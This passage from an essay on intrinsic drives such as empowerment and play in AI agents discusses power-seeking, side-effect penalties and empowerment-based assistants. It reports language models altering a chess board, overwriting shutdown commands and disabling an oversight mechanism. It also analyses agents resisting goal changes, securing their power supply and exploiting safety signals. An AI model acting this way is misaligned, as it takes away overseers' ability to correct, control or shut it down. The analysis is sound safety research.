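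A drive for empowerment can also give an agent a reason to interfere with people who mean it no harm. Suppose an agent controls a lamp, but a housemate reverses its choice one time in ten. The agent then has 0.53 bits of empowerment over the lamp. If it locks the housemate out of the room, it has 1 bit. The agent has this reason to lock the housemate out even if it doesn't dislike them or want the lamp on. Other people's freedom reduces the agent's empowerment by making the results of its actions less certain.

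An exploration bonus creates less of an incentive to control people permanently, because someone whose behaviour is completely predictable provides little new information. It could still lead an agent to provoke people to see how they react, or to break into places it hasn't seen. If it read someone's secrets, losing interest afterwards wouldn't undo the harm.

Power isn't always zero-sum. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings but would each go along with anyone else's suggestion. Each could get any pizza they liked, so they all have complete power over the order. But if they want different toppings and none of them will give way, one person can get their way only if the others can't stop them. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that an agent may do better by cooperating even then, but this holds mainly while it needs the others.

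### Could designers copy the limits on play?

Animals' drive to play has limits. It weakens when they have played enough or are hungry or frightened, and in rats it also weakens after puberty. Animals also often hold back while playing. Each of these limits has a rough counterpart in engineering.

A cap like the one in the worked example is the counterpart of having played enough. It removes the reward for further gains when the future is certain, but it may not when the agent could lose what it has. Suppose there is an even chance that an accident will soon cut the agent's reachable states to an eighth. With 8 states, it would either keep its 3 bits or drop to one state and 0 bits, for an average of 1.5. With 64 states, it would have at least 8 left either way, so it would be sure of its 3 bits. The extra states therefore add 1.5b to the agent's expected reward, and it gives up 0.2 of its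 task reward for them if b is above 0.133.

A capped agent may therefore build up reserves, and it has a similar reason to avoid being switched off. The agents that Christov-Moore and colleagues propose raise the same problem. Their homeostatic drive, to keep the body in working order, seems satisfiable, like hunger, but it leads them to seek empowerment, which they can pursue without limit. None of the studies described here trained agents with a capped empowerment reward, so we don't know how such agents would behave.

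Designers could instead reward the agent for POWER, which levels off by itself. With a weight of 3, going from 8 states to 64 would be worth 0.29 to the agent, so it would give up 0.2 of task reward to do so. All further increases together would be worth less than 0.05, so it would not give up another 0.2 for them. The agent would still seek power, but much less persistently. Designers would also have to decide which possible goals to average over.

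Young animals mostly play when they are safe and well fed. Designers could similarly let the drive operate only in a simulator, or only when nothing important is at stake. Thorstad proposed Dreamland as an objection to Turner and colleagues, but it also suggests an extreme version of this approach. An agent that values reachable states for their own sake might be content there. A thousand states, each one step from all the others, would give it almost 10 bits, compared with 4.64 bits for a robot looking three steps ahead on an open floor.

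Dreamland is a thought experiment, and it could fail in practice because the computers running it would be in the outside world. An agent that looked far enough ahead would have a reason to secure the computers' power supply before going in. It might also find that the outside world offered more options than Dreamland did. Letting the drive operate only when nothing important is at stake could also fail, because the agent might learn to influence the signal used to identify those times. Metoyer's agents abandoned their tasks once they had an easier way to satisfy their drives, which shows how readily a trained agent can exploit such a gap.

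Restraint, such as a rat giving up an advantage during play, is harder to copy. The nearest engineering method is to penalise an agent for side effects. Turner's doctoral thesis (2022) formalised this problem alongside the results on power. Some methods penalise an agent for making states unreachable, and others for changing its own ability to achieve a set of additional goals. A fixed penalty for each bit the agent gained would only reduce b. With a penalty of 0.05 per bit, the agent in the worked example would do its task if b were 0.1, but would still take the extra access if b were 0.2.

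Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that such penalties can miss harm to other people. If a household robot takes over a door and opens it on its own schedule, a resident can still get to both rooms but no longer decides when. Because no state has become unreachable, a penalty for lost access would not apply, but a measure of the resident's empowerment would fall. This argument, which is based on how the measures work, suggests that restraint requires attention to what other people can do.

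Rats play less after puberty, and an agent's intrinsic drive could similarly be made to weaken on a schedule. Dai and colleagues' language models did better with an exploration bonus that shrank during training, but an agent may keep a preference after the reward for it is gone. An agent that plans ahead may also resist the change, since preserving its goals is a convergent instrumental goal. If it wants capability and expects its designers to remove that desire, it can expect to have less capability later and may try to stop them.

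A drive that expires on a set date might avoid this. For example, an agent that values only the capability it has before June has no reason to preserve that desire into July, but it would still have a reason to gain as much capability as it could by the end of May.

Copying the limits of animal play perfectly would not guarantee that a learning agent is harmless. Animals can show restraint in play and still use it to learn which others they can dominate, as young marmots seem to do.

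### Agents that increase other people's options

Designers can reward an agent for increasing someone else's empowerment instead of limiting its drive to increase its own. Turner and colleagues cite game experiments in which agents that maximised a human player's empowerment were helpful, while agents that minimised it acted as adversaries. This approach is attractive because the agent doesn't have to know what the person wants.

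*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied this to an assistant that suggests code. When programmers write routine code, their next words are easy to predict, so they have little influence over what comes next. The assistant should write the routine code and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

To train it, the team took programs written by people and cut each one off at a random point. A language model then estimated the probability of the text that followed. The assistant learned to produce the longest continuation whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the running product is 0.9, 0.81, 0.65 and 0.19, so the assistant learns to write three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

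In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% less of the text they had accepted, although it made 38% fewer suggestions. In tests with a language model playing the programmer, the assistant more than doubled the share of problems solved at the first attempt, compared with the best alternative.

The result shows that an assistant can be more useful by doing less. It is weak evidence about how an agent would treat people's power more generally, because this assistant only learned when to stop typing. Predictability is also an imperfect guide to what people want to decide for themselves. For example, a programmer might want to think about a line that deletes old files, even if the line is standard.

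Yang and colleagues studied how assisting one person affects another person nearby. They simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. One kind of assistant learned to increase the user's empowerment. The other inferred where the user wanted to go and helped them get there. Neither received any reward for helping or harming the bystander. The table shows the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

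| What the assistant could do | Increasing the user's empowerment | Serving the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The gap in the last row probably comes from how each assistant treated the bystander's movements. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant serving an inferred goal treated them as noise that obscured the user's goal, so it froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. The other assistant's calculation of the user's options already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to interfere. Whether a more capable assistant did more or less harm therefore depended on its objective.

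Some of this harm was neglect. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it never helped the user. An assistant acting at random would sometimes free the bystander, so the comparison counts a failure to help as disempowerment. In another layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the session, which blocked the bystander even though the assistant had no aim of harming it.

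In a preliminary test on 110 layouts, Yang and colleagues rewarded the assistant equally for the user's and the bystander's empowerment. An assistant that considered only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Someone also has to decide how much weight to give each person, and the assistant has to know what every bystander can do. That is feasible in a 5-by-5 grid with one bystander but would be much harder in a hospital or an office.

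### What trained agents have done

Summerfield and colleagues review several reports of power-seeking in language models. In one, agents playing chess against a strong program sometimes altered the board in their favour, especially after being told that they couldn't win by normal play. In another, models were told to shut down partway through a set of maths problems. Some overwrote the shutdown command, occasionally even when explicitly told not to.

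In a third experiment, models received a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, with the instruction that nothing else mattered. They then found information suggesting that their developers wanted something different, and some were willing to disable an oversight mechanism to keep pursuing the original goal.

Each of these agents had a task that its behaviour could help with. The chess players were trying to win, or at least behaved as if they were, and the models that avoided shutdown still had problems to solve. If their behaviour is evidence of power-seeking at all, it is therefore evidence of seeking power as a means to something else. Training that rewards models for finishing tasks could produce a habit of removing obstacles without any interest in control or survival. Newer models have also overtaken the ones in these reports, so the reports are a poor guide to how often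 such behaviour occurs now.

Yang and colleagues' assistants increased or served somebody else's power, and the bystander's loss was a side effect. They weren't trying to increase their own power, even as a means. Ji and colleagues' ant, which walked to the middle of its arena and stayed there, comes closer to valuing options as an end, but its designers had rewarded it for having options. The key-collecting agent is the clearest of these cases of a means apparently becoming an end without being rewarded as one, though having keys in a simple game is very different from having power over people.

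The shutdown experiment would be more informative if experimenters let a model finish all its maths problems, told it that no more were coming, and only then instructed it to shut down. A model that had resisted only to complete its work should now comply. One that still overwrote the command might value staying on for its own sake, or it might do so out of learned habit. To distinguish between these, the experimenters could block the usual method and see whether the model looked for another way to keep running.
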